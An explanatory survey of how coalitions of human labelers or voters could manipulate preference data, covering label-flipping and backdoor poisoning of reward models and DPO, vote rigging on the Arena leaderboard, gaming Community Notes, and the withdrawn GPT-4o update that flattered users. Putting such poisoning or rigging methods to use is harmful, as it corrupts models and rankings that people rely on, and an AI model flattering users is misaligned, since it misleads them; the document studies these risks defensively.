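Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reward accuracy with influence, partly because payments involve complicated billing. In each round, labelers report the probability that one response is better than another, and the developer trains on a weighted average of their reports. Customers then use the model, and their experience shows which response was really better. The developer multiplies each labeler's weight by

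1 − α · (her average squared error in that round)

where α is a small positive number. If a labeler believes the probability is 70%, her expected squared error is 0.21 if she says so and 0.30 if she says 100%. Honesty therefore maximises her expected weight.

If labelers care only about their own weight, this also works against coalitions. Each labeler's weight depends only on her own reports and the customers' verdicts, so her partners can't increase it unless they also pose as customers.

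Kleine Buening and colleagues object that labelers are more likely to care about the policy. Whether a median is truthful depends on what labelers want. Hao and Duan find that even a median isn't truthful in their model, where labelers want their own report to be the median and so all converge on some arbitrary number. When labelers instead want the outcome to be close to their ideal, the median is strategyproof.

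Labelers who care about the policy could answer honestly for many rounds to build up weight and then lie on a topic that matters to them. With 100 labelers and 1,000 rounds, the recommended α is about 0.064, so a labeler loses at most 6.4% of her weight in a round. If she lies on only one of 50 prompts, the lie reduces her weight by at most 0.13%.

The scheme also needs a truth that the developer can check. Customers can reveal whether a summary left something out, but on matters of taste they can only add their own preferences. Suppose 80% of customers prefer one response. A labeler who sides with the other 20% and always reports her own preference would have about 2% of a majority labeler's weight after 100 rounds at the same α. She could avoid this by reporting 80%, but she would then be predicting the customers' preferences instead of stating her own, and the proof of honesty assumes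 that the two are the same.

Learning may be slow as well. Hao and Duan prove that over T rounds with N labelers, the total squared error exceeds the best single labeler's by at most 3√(T · ln(N)/2). With 100 labelers and weekly rounds, this bound would take about 160 years to fall below 0.05 per round. Actual learning could be much faster. The average excess error fell in their simulations, although these used randomly generated preferences and verdicts.

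### Whether labelers care about the model or their wage

A labeler who earns a flat fee and never uses the model has no reason to lie about her preferences, alone or in a group, so every aggregation rule is strategyproof for her. She may still click through the comparisons without reading them, and median aggregation doesn't make her more careful. Peer payments can reward care, but they also give her a reason to collude.

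VCG suits such workers poorly because it relies on them reporting how much each outcome is worth to them. A labeler who doesn't care about the model would truthfully report a value of zero, even if she knows exactly which response is better. VCG fits clients and advertisers, who have a stake in the output and already expect to pay. But it measures their stakes in money, so richer participants have more influence. In the Pell Grant example, families who find the information mildly annoying might outbid students who need it.

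A labeler who cares about both the model and her wage has less to gain from lying when her influence on the model is small. Suppose 10,000 labelers give one answer each, and each answer changes the probability of some response by 1/10,000. If a labeler would pay $100 to make that response certain instead of impossible, a lie is worth about one cent to her. The six-cent loss from lying in the peer prediction example would deter her.

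A company that controls 1,000 of those accounts can change the probability by ten percentage points. If making the response certain is worth $1 million to the company, the change is worth $100,000, while losing six cents on each account costs it only $60.

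## Controlled experiments on preference data

The company with 1,000 accounts could shift a response's probability by ten percentage points because we assumed that every answer has the same fixed effect. A real reward model generalizes to responses that nobody has rated, so researchers have to measure how false answers affect it.

### Flipping a share of the labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained 56 reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 pairs of chatbot responses. In most runs, Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of the pairs, up to half of them. Wu then tested all the models on the same 8,552 pairs with their original labels. The table gives results for the smaller of two architectures, which has 86 million parameters. The last column shows how often a statistical test could distinguish the model from one trained on the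 original labels.

| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs with a different predicted winner | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% | 64% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% | 100% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% | 100% |

A developer who watched only accuracy would probably miss the change at 10%. The statistical test would often catch it, but it requires a model trained on clean labels, which a developer with a corrupted dataset doesn't have. Large errors have gone unnoticed before. According to Wu, a scoring bug in the widely used UltraFeedback dataset affected the preferred response in nearly half of all examples, and people found it only by inspecting the data manually months after the release.

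The average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses shrinks faster than accuracy as more labels are false. Wu estimates that the gap halves when 16% of labels are false for the small model and when 33% are false for a model with 2 billion parameters. Production reward models usually have at least 7 billion parameters and might tolerate more false labels. Shen, Sharma and Qin reported in 2024 that reward models appear robust to random label flips below 30% to 40%, which fits the accuracy figures better than the reward gaps.

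It isn't surprising that accuracy holds up. If a share s of labels flips at random, a win rate of p becomes

½ + (1 − 2s) · (p − ½)

Flipping 30% of preference labels shrinks the preferred response's lead to 40% of its original size, but that response stays ahead. With enough data, a reward model should therefore keep picking the right winner until half the labels are flipped.

A coalition can change the results more than the same share of random label flips because its members all choose the same response. Suppose 60% of honest labelers prefer response B to response A. If 30% of all labels flip at random, B still wins 54% of comparisons. If a coalition with 30% of the labels always chooses A, B wins only 42%. Experiments with random flips therefore overstate how large a coalition has to be to reverse the majority preference.

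Wu also chose which labels to flip by reward gap. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the largest gaps left the signal mostly intact, and the small model changed its predicted winner in 23% of test pairs. Flipping the 30% with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both architectures, and the small model changed its predicted winner in 40% of test pairs. Labelers can't see reward gaps, but they can often tell a close comparison from an easy one, so a coalition could concentrate its false answers on the close ones.

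To see how this affects a model's output, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and selected the one each reward model scored highest. Wu then scored these selections with the model trained on the original labels. That model's own selections scored 0.335 higher than a random response, while those of the model trained with 50% of labels flipped scored no higher than a random response. Every corrupted model still gave its own selections higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who relied on those scores would think selection was working. The comparison isn't neutral, since the model used for grading also scored its own selections. Wu also didn't train a policy by reinforcement learning.

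### Small doses with narrow aims

Attackers who want a specific hidden behaviour have needed far less data. *SAFER* (2025) describes how Pathmanathan and colleagues planted backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger, by poisoning as little as 0.5% of the comparisons. They targeted direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In 2024 a different Wu and co-authors manipulated models by flipping only 0.3% of labels.

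*PoisonBench*, by Fu and colleagues, tested a range of models and found that the effect of poisoning was log-linear in the share of data poisoned, according to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025). If this means that the effect grows with the logarithm of the share, going from 0.5% to 1% would add as much as going from 5% to 10%, and the first few poisoned comparisons would matter most.

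*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that an attacker who adds comparisons to a fixed dataset may need many of them to mislead RLHF. The proof is compatible with the experimental results if the attackers have different aims. An attacker who supplies only 0.5% of the dataset may still supply almost all the comparisons that contain a rare trigger, but one who wants to change the model's general behaviour has to outweigh honest answers to the same questions.

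Many simulated attackers write their own prompts and responses, but *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the most realistic attacker is an annotator who can change only the labels. It also shows how to replace a given set of false labels with a smaller set that produces the same reward function. Older experiments may therefore have used more poisoned data than an efficient attacker needs.

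These experiments measure how far a model moves or how much worse it becomes. The attackers have no preferences about ordinary responses, so we can't calculate whether a coalition's members would be better off.

### What random dictatorship costs on real choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues varied the training rule while keeping participants' answers fixed. In four datasets, they estimated each participant's weights from that person's own choices, then compared random dictatorship with the policy that maximises average utility. Participants in the kidney data chose which of two patients should receive a transplant. The food data came from 19 people involved with 412 Food Rescue, a charity that distributes surplus food. Moral Machine participants chose whom a vehicle should spare in an unavoidable accident, and in the Community Alignment data, 2,387 annotators compared chatbot responses.

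| Dataset | Features | Comparisons per person | Choices predicted correctly | Average majority margin | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 5 | 480 | 88% | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | 15 | 57 | 75% | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 7 | 45 | 80% | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 20 | 69 | 60% | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The comparison counts and prediction rates come from a separate test of the linear model, which used 77 people for the kidney data and a sample of 200 for the Moral Machine.

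Random dictatorship's loss depends on the margin because the rule picks each response with probability equal to the share of labelers who prefer it. If a share p prefers the response with the higher total utility, the rule achieves a fraction 2p − 1 of the best possible gain over a coin toss, which equals the majority's margin. A margin of 0.66 corresponds to an 83–17 split, so if every kidney choice had that margin, the loss would be 34%. The actual loss is less than half that, which implies that people agreed more on the choices where more was at stake. The same is true of the other three datasets.

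Wojtowicz and colleagues give a related reason why the losses stayed limited. Random dictatorship does worst when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. The researchers didn't find this pattern. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on whether a feature counts for or against a recipient but differed on how much. In the other two datasets, they often disagreed about the direction too.

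The loss is "limited" compared with the theoretical worst case, where it can approach 100%. A developer might still find a 42% loss unacceptable. The percentage also depends on the starting point, which here is a coin toss. If we measured from the policy with the lowest average utility, every loss would be half as large.

The method used to estimate intensity may also hide the harmful pattern. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person's weights are large if her choices are consistent, and the fitting method penalized large weights. Someone with an urgent need that the features don't capture would therefore look almost indifferent. The students who need the Pell Grant could be in such a dataset without appearing as an intense minority.

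The linear model seems less of a problem. The kidney data was the only dataset where adding squared features improved both measures of predictive fit. If the richer model were correct, choosing the policy with the linear model would reduce welfare by about 1% there and by at most 4% in any of the four datasets.

We can also use these figures to estimate how much utility is lost by resisting manipulation by groups. If every labeler is equally likely to be drawn, average utility under random dictatorship equals the mean of the average utilities that would result from making each labeler the only dictator. If the developer instead draws one labeler at random in advance, announces her name and follows her preferences on every query, the expected loss is again between 15.7% and 41.8%. No coalition can profit under this rule, while random dictatorship allows trades like Ann and Bea's. But one unusual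 person may then decide everything. Random dictatorship spreads the influence, and of the rules that Wojtowicz and colleagues compared, it produced the smallest differences in welfare between people when they chose consistently.

All of these calculations treat the recorded choices as honest, so they can't show how much of the welfare-maximising policy's advantage would survive exaggeration.

### Proportional rules on films and language models

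Kim and colleagues simulated a manipulating group in their film experiment. In each of 50 runs, they drew 100,000 comparisons from the rankings of 1,297 people and trained several rules on those comparisons. One group of people with the same favourite film could then change its rankings while everyone else stayed honest.

With 20 films, the average group contains 5% of the population, so the average gains described earlier are weak evidence of what a group with 30% could do. The simulation also leaves out deals between people with different favourites, like the one Ann and Bea used to defeat the median rule.

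Kim and colleagues also measured each rule's proportionality by dividing each film's probability by its share of first choices and taking the smallest ratio. A score of 1 means every film gets at least its share, and 0 means some group's favourite never appears. RLHF and Nash learning both scored 0, while the proportional rule scored 0.49. Making the proportional rule favour widely preferred films strongly enough to match RLHF's win rate lowered its score to 0.

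They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model. In one test, 1,000 simulated evaluators ranked ten colours as answers to questions such as "What is your favorite color?" In the other tests, 80% of the simulated evaluators wanted one level of expertise or style and 20% wanted another. GPT-4.1 wrote the responses for each group and later judged which group the trained model's answers suited. The win rates compare the fine-tuned model with the model before fine-tuning.

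| Test | Proportional rule: win rate | Proportional rule: score | DPO: win rate | DPO: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 62% | 0.09 | 86% | 0.00 |
| Expertise | 76% | 0.14 | 77% | 0.13 |
| Style | 84% | 0.50 | 85% | 0.38 |

With only two kinds of response, the rule should in theory reproduce the 80–20 split exactly and score 1. A score of 0.14 could mean that the smaller group's preferred kind appears in 3% of responses instead of 20%. Kim and colleagues attribute the weak contrast with DPO to errors by the model that classified the responses. The pull towards the original model may also contribute. In either case, the guarantee that held for a table of 20 films did not fully hold for a language model.

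No group misreported in the language-model tests, so we can't tell from them whether the limit on manipulation still holds after training. Sun and colleagues' tests of VCG payments on Llama-2 7B did include false reports, but only from one simulated group at a time. Neither project trained a language model with human labelers who had a reason to lie.

### Whether labelers have stable preferences to misreport

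To observe strategic labeling directly, an experimenter would have to tell people how training combines their answers and give them a stake in the resulting model. Even then, people might not exploit this knowledge very well. Participants in Casella and Palfrey's vote-trading experiment often made trades that had no effect, and a voting rule is easier to understand than a reward model.

Participants in the labeling experiments below had no such stake. The results are relevant to the prior question of whether a labeler's honest answers are stable enough to define what would count as a lie.

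Wu asked 50 people recruited through Prolific to compare 20 pairs of chatbot responses each. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected, described it as their choice and asked them to justify it. They objected in 18 of 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

In 69 cases, the justification matched the response the person had chosen, which suggests that they remembered their reasons. In 42 cases it matched the substitute, and in 71 it was too vague to assign. People therefore clearly defended a choice they hadn't made in about a fifth of the swaps, so the results don't mean that 91% of labels are arbitrary. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, but two people can disagree even if each has a firm opinion.

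Asking the same person the same thing twice is a better test of stability. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items that one annotator had rated on a 100-point scale, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found that 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

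They also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of her pairs. Only 136 of the 683 pairs were inconsistent, so annotators with a rate of 56% or higher supplied at most 241 pairs. The typical annotator therefore probably had only a few pairs, which makes the 56% a rough estimate.

Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 PRISM cases in which the text was identical but the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference, often because the content was trivial, and that 14 reflected a view formed on the spot. Because these cases were already known to be inconsistent, the proportions can't be generalized to all labels.

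People seem to answer more consistently when the question is concrete. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that 23% of comparisons in the kidney data repeated an earlier question, and that participants changed their answer on only 6.9% of those repeats. Participants were choosing between two patients described by five facts, which is a narrower task than rating a chatbot's reply from 0 to 100.

Individual labelers' preferences are hard to measure even when they are lasting. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) finds stable differences in how PRISM participants weigh features of a response, but its estimates for individual people reproduced poorly because each person had a short history. This is a problem for the median algorithm and random dictatorship, since both depend on each labeler's individual preferences. In a similar check, Wojtowicz and colleagues split each person's comparisons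 in half and used each half to estimate how much including each participant helps or harms every other participant. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.90 in the kidney data, which has hundreds of comparisons per person, but at only 0.39 in Community Alignment.

Labelers without a settled view have no reason to lie, but their answers make it easier for others to gain by lying. A coalition of 10% of labelers can reverse a majority of up to 56% of the other labelers. If half of those others answer at random, the coalition can reverse a majority of up to 61% of those who do have a view.

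Removing inconsistent labelers could increase the proportion of colluders. If a filter removed half of the honest labelers and none of the colluders, whose script keeps them consistent, the coalition's share would rise from 10% to 18%. The filter could also favour one side of an honest disagreement. In PluriHarms, the more consistent annotators tended to rate content as more harmful. The way consistency is measured may partly explain this, since someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 will rarely give the same item two ratings 15 points apart.

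## Observations of deployed feedback and rating systems

People have manipulated Borda counts together in real elections. Kiribati uses the rule for some elections, and Benjamin Reilly found that voters there manipulated results by ranking candidates falsely, and factions did so by putting up extra candidates. The same tactics seem far less effective in Nauru, where a first choice counts 1 point, a second choice 1/2, a third 1/3 and so on. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann et al., 2026) cites both cases because most rankings of language models also reduce to a Borda count.

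In the colour example, red wins with honest answers, but if we remove green, blue beats red by three votes to two. Red's supporters can therefore win without anyone lying by adding green to the ballot.

### Leaderboards built on votes

The best-known ranking of this kind is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. It fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes to give each AI model a single score. On the site's scale, a lead of 100 points predicts a win rate of 64%.

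An attacker who wants to promote one model has to recognize it first. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, identified most models with more than 95% accuracy by counting the words in their responses to well-chosen prompts. Their simulated attacker votes for the target whenever it appears and otherwise abstains. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, point out that the target appears in only about 1% of contests. Their attacker also votes in the others, because a vote between two rivals changes their scores and can move the target past one of them. Fleisig and colleagues simplify this method to voting for the target if it appears and for the worse model otherwise.

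| Study | Existing votes | Simulated attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1.7 million | 3,127 votes, cast during 206,000 contests | 5th place to 1st |
| Huang and colleagues | 1.7 million | 381 votes, cast during 24,000 contests | 129th place to 125th |
| Min and colleagues | 1.7 million | 20,000 contests, voting only on the target | Average rise of 4 places |
| Min and colleagues | 1.7 million | 20,000 contests, voting on every pair | Average rise of about 10 places |
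| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | Up to 2,000 votes on any pair | 2 or 3 places for many models |
| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | Up to 10,000 votes on any pair | Up to 20 places |

The last two rows probably overstate the danger to Arena's main ranking, which has more than 5 million votes. Fleisig and colleagues find that the number of false votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so 10,000 false votes in their dataset would correspond to about 500,000 on the main ranking. New models are easier to move because they start with few votes. Under its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena lists a model once its rating is stable, which takes at least 1,000 votes. In a study reported by The Decoder, removing only 0.003% of the ratings changed the top-ranked model, but the researchers chose which ratings to remove after seeing all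 of them, which an attacker casting new votes can't do.

None of these teams cast false votes on the live site. When Huang and colleagues published their paper in January 2025, Arena knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. Manipulation could already be profitable, though, because the betting site Polymarket was using the leaderboard to settle bets on which company would have the top model at the end of that month (Mousterou, 2025). An anonymous forum user later claimed to have rigged votes with a script and won thousands of dollars on such bets. Arena's operators replied that a script wouldn't get past their filters. Outsiders can't tell who was right without the voting records.

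### What Arena's defences can stop

Before Huang and colleagues reported the weakness in August 2024, Arena limited how often people could vote, looked for suspicious users, blocked bots and discarded votes when a response revealed a model's name. It then began adding logins and another bot test. These measures mainly raise the cost of a Sybil attack, in which one actor uses many accounts. Huang and colleagues estimate that an attack without any defences in place would cost about $440, nearly all of it for training the software that recognizes the target. If each account were limited to 100 contests, the attack in the first row of the table would need 2,060 accounts. If the site also rejected repeated prompts, new prompts would cost the attacker about $2.20 each, or roughly $450,000 in total.

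Detecting attackers by their unusual voting patterns is less reliable. In Min and colleagues' simulations, an attacker who voted normally about 20% of the time cut the detection rate to 20% and lost less than 15% of the gain in rank. Spreading the votes over several accounts makes each account look less suspicious. The site could instead discard individual votes that contradict the models' past win rates, but the target model still rose by 6 or 7 places under the strictest filter they tried. That filter would also discard honest votes for a model that had recently improved.

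A group of real people is even harder to stop. Huang and colleagues concede that a rich attacker could hire many users who would escape detection. Requiring users to log in doesn't help, because each of these people has a genuine account.

Some attacks on a leaderboard involve no false votes. Fleisig and colleagues moved one model from 33rd place to 18th by adding contests in Hungarian, a language in which it did well. Adding ten copies of a well-chosen rival raised some models by up to 15 places, and combining the two methods raised one by 45. A strategyproof rule would not prevent either kind of attack. When Fleisig and colleagues tested a weighting like Nauru's against the copies, it cut the largest rise from 15 places to 8 but slightly increased the average, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

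### How leaderboard votes can reach a model

Arena uses similar mathematics to RLHF, but it scores whole models and doesn't train them. RLHF is easier to manipulate in one respect, because an Arena attacker has to work out which model wrote each response, while a labeler who wants to change a policy only needs to read the responses.

The votes can still affect which models people use. Companies test unreleased versions on the site under code names, and LMArena tells users that their feedback can influence which models move forward. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. A coalition that changed which version ranked first could change which one is released, without altering any training data. LMArena also gives companies the conversations from these tests to help them improve their models. If a company trains on that data, the site becomes part of its training pipeline,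 but outsiders usually can't tell whether it does.

### Community Notes

Community Notes, on the social network X, lets volunteers attach short corrections to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and X shows it publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the formula behind this, which predicts each rating as

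μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

Community Notes on X scores a rating as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. Its algorithm models each rating as μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ, where μ is the average rating and iᵤ measures how generous the rater is. The algorithm learns each rater's position, fᵤ, from past ratings, and in practice this position usually matches the rater's politics. The note's slant is fₙ, and iₙ is the support that slant doesn't explain. A note needs an iₙ above 0.40 to be shown as helpful.

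If we hold the raters' numbers fixed, scoring a note amounts to drawing a straight line through its ratings, with raters' positions on the horizontal axis. The slope is fₙ, and iₙ is the height of the line at the centre minus the baseline μ + iᵤ. Suppose the baseline is 0.2, ten raters at −0.5 all call a note helpful and ten at 0.5 all reject it. The line then has a height of 0.5 at the centre, so iₙ is 0.30 and the note stays hidden. If a thousand more supporters join at −0.5, the line doesn't move. But if only three accounts at 0.5 call the note helpful, iₙ rises to about 0.42 and the note appears. (The real algorithm also penalizes large values, so it would need somewhat different numbers.)

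A one-sided coalition therefore gains nothing from size alone and needs accounts on the other side. Selvam and colleagues simulated how one actor could control accounts on both sides. The actor predicts each note's slant from its text, then has each account rate existing notes as a person with the desired politics would. After 100 ratings each, 100 simulated accounts had positions spread from −0.4 to 0.4. They could then all support the same note and look like a broad consensus.

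Selvam and colleagues next used real ratings from X to calculate how many extra ratings a note would need to pass the threshold. Among notes less than two weeks old with scores below the median, up to 10.7% could pass with fewer than ten. That figure assumes accounts with positions anywhere from −1 to 1, and it falls to 7.0% with the narrower range that the simulated accounts reached. None of the notes that raters had clearly rejected could pass with so few extra ratings.

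In some cases, a coalition could also help a note by rating it unhelpful. If every rater so far is near −0.5 and likes the note, a rater at −1 who rejects it makes the line steeper, which can raise the note's score.

Ten accounts would cost about $30 a month in phone plans, plus 50 cents' worth of time for the votes, at five cents each. The ratings needed to establish the accounts' positions would add $50, assuming 100 ratings per account at the same rate, although the accounts could then be used on other notes.

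The study covers only the core formula, and several of its authors work on Community Notes. X also looks for accounts that often rate the same notes the same way, rechecks scores without its most active raters, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. An attacker who already has accounts on both sides can easily meet the last requirement. As part of the project, X added a check that recomputes a note's score using only ratings it had requested from contributors. If the two scores differ too much, the note stays hidden. An attacker can't choose which accounts X asks, so if X asked 1% of raters, the attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, at a cost of around $3,000 per note.

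Groups of real people could manipulate the ratings in other ways. Partisans on one side could disguise their politics, but they would have to rate many notes they dislike as helpful. Two groups on opposite sides could, without hiding their politics, rate each other's weak notes as helpful, much as Ann and Bea traded votes on humour and detail. Such a trade is more valuable because notes need support from both sides, though X might notice if the same people kept doing it.

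A coalition may also want to hide helpful notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found in simulations that bad raters could completely degrade the algorithm when they made up 5–20% of all raters, depending on how polarized the other raters were. Coordinated raters could suppress helpful notes with one slant and leave the others largely unaffected. Because the raters were artificial, these percentages are weaker evidence about the platform X than Selvam and colleagues' count, which used real ratings.

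Community Notes is further from RLHF than Arena is, because its ratings determine whether a note that someone has already written is published. It would be much closer to RLHF if a developer trained a model to write notes that score well.

### Tournesol

Tournesol asks volunteers to compare YouTube videos and uses their answers to recommend videos. *Tournesol* (2021) set out the aim of building a large, secure database of reliable human judgments. *Solidago* (2022), which its developers have since updated, describes the method the site has used since September 2023. It has six steps:

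1. Give each user a trust score, based partly on which other users vouch for them.
2. Turn trust into voting rights for each video.
3. Fit a separate preference model to each user's comparisons.
4. Put the users' scores on a common scale.
5. Combine the scores in a way that limits each person's influence.
6. Convert the results into scores that people can read.

Like the median algorithm for RLHF, this method fits one model per person before combining them. The trust scores target fake accounts, because an actor can create a thousand accounts more easily than it can persuade trusted users to vouch for them. The scores do little against a thousand real fans of a channel. The second-to-last step limits each fan's influence, but the fans' combined influence still grows with their number, as it does with a geometric median.

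More than 10,000 Tournesol users had supplied about 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos, so each video had appeared in about 11 comparisons on average. Even a small group could therefore supply most of the comparisons for an obscure video. The developers tested how accuracy changes with the share of trustworthy users, but they used simulated data. Tournesol shows that a platform can run this kind of rule with thousands of people, but we don't know how well the rule would withstand a determined coalition.

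### Who labels for AI developers

The most useful public accounts of labeling at AI companies are several years old. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. OpenAI screened candidates partly on how often they agreed with its researchers. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. To save money, OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons.

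In the same year, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which introduced HH-RLHF, the dataset whose labels Wu later flipped. In an early phase, about 20 crowdworkers supplied roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic decided which workers to keep mainly by reading samples of their conversations. Its researchers agreed with the workers' preferences only about 63% of the time.

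A coalition could be very small in pipelines like these. If OpenAI's 40 contractors had done equal amounts of work, four of them would have supplied 10% of the labels, enough to reverse a majority of up to 56% among the other labels. Three typical members of Anthropic's most active group would have supplied about 12%.

Screening would probably not have caught colluding labelers. They could answer the test honestly and start lying once hired, and when only one person judges each comparison, there is no second answer to check theirs against. Even a second answer might not expose them, because honest people often disagree. OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If one of them reversed 5% of her answers, her agreement with the others would fall to about 71%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a sample of a thousand comparisons.

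The guidelines also complicate what counts as a misreport. OpenAI told its labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling training data. A labeler who prefers a more cautious response but follows this instruction answers against her own preferences, as the developer wants. For the developer, she misreports when she departs from the guidelines.

With hired labelers, fake accounts are mainly a risk where people work remotely and one person can register several times. A labeling company can also act like one person with many accounts if it tells its workers how to answer. A developer that buys labels from only one company has no labels from other sources to compare them with.

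### Thumbs-up votes

Ratings from ordinary users are more like votes on Arena, since anyone can open an account, choose the prompts and vote as often as the product allows. At least one developer, OpenAI, has used such votes in training. In the spring of 2025, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model flattered users too much. OpenAI explained that the update had included a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in ChatGPT. It thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

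OpenAI didn't blame a coalition, and the episode could have happened without one, since many users may have liked being flattered. It shows that product feedback can noticeably change a widely used model. We can't estimate how many false votes would have had the same effect, because OpenAI didn't publish the number of votes or the weight it gave them.

Recent documents describe labeling in less detail than the 2022 papers. The GPT-5 system card, for example, mentions data from users and human trainers only as broad categories.

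### Why the lack of known cases tells us little

There appears to be no documented case of a coalition misreporting its preferences to change a model in a production RLHF pipeline. This may be because such coalitions are rare, since labelers who work only for a wage have little reason to organize.

Even if such coalitions existed, we would probably not hear about them. Suppose a developer had a 20% chance of noticing a coalition and a 10% chance of publishing what it found. Each coalition would then have a 2% chance of becoming public, and there would be about a 90% chance that five coalitions all stayed secret. The real chances are unknown, but both could well be this low. Companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet about bad data, and outside researchers don't have the records of who gave which answer. By contrast, researchers could study the problem on X because the company publishes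 its ratings and code.

A developer could look for coalitions among its users the way X now checks its notes. It could ask a random sample of users to rate responses and compare their ratings with the votes that people volunteer. A large gap on one subject would be a reason to investigate it, but not proof of collusion, since people who volunteer often feel more strongly than those who don't.
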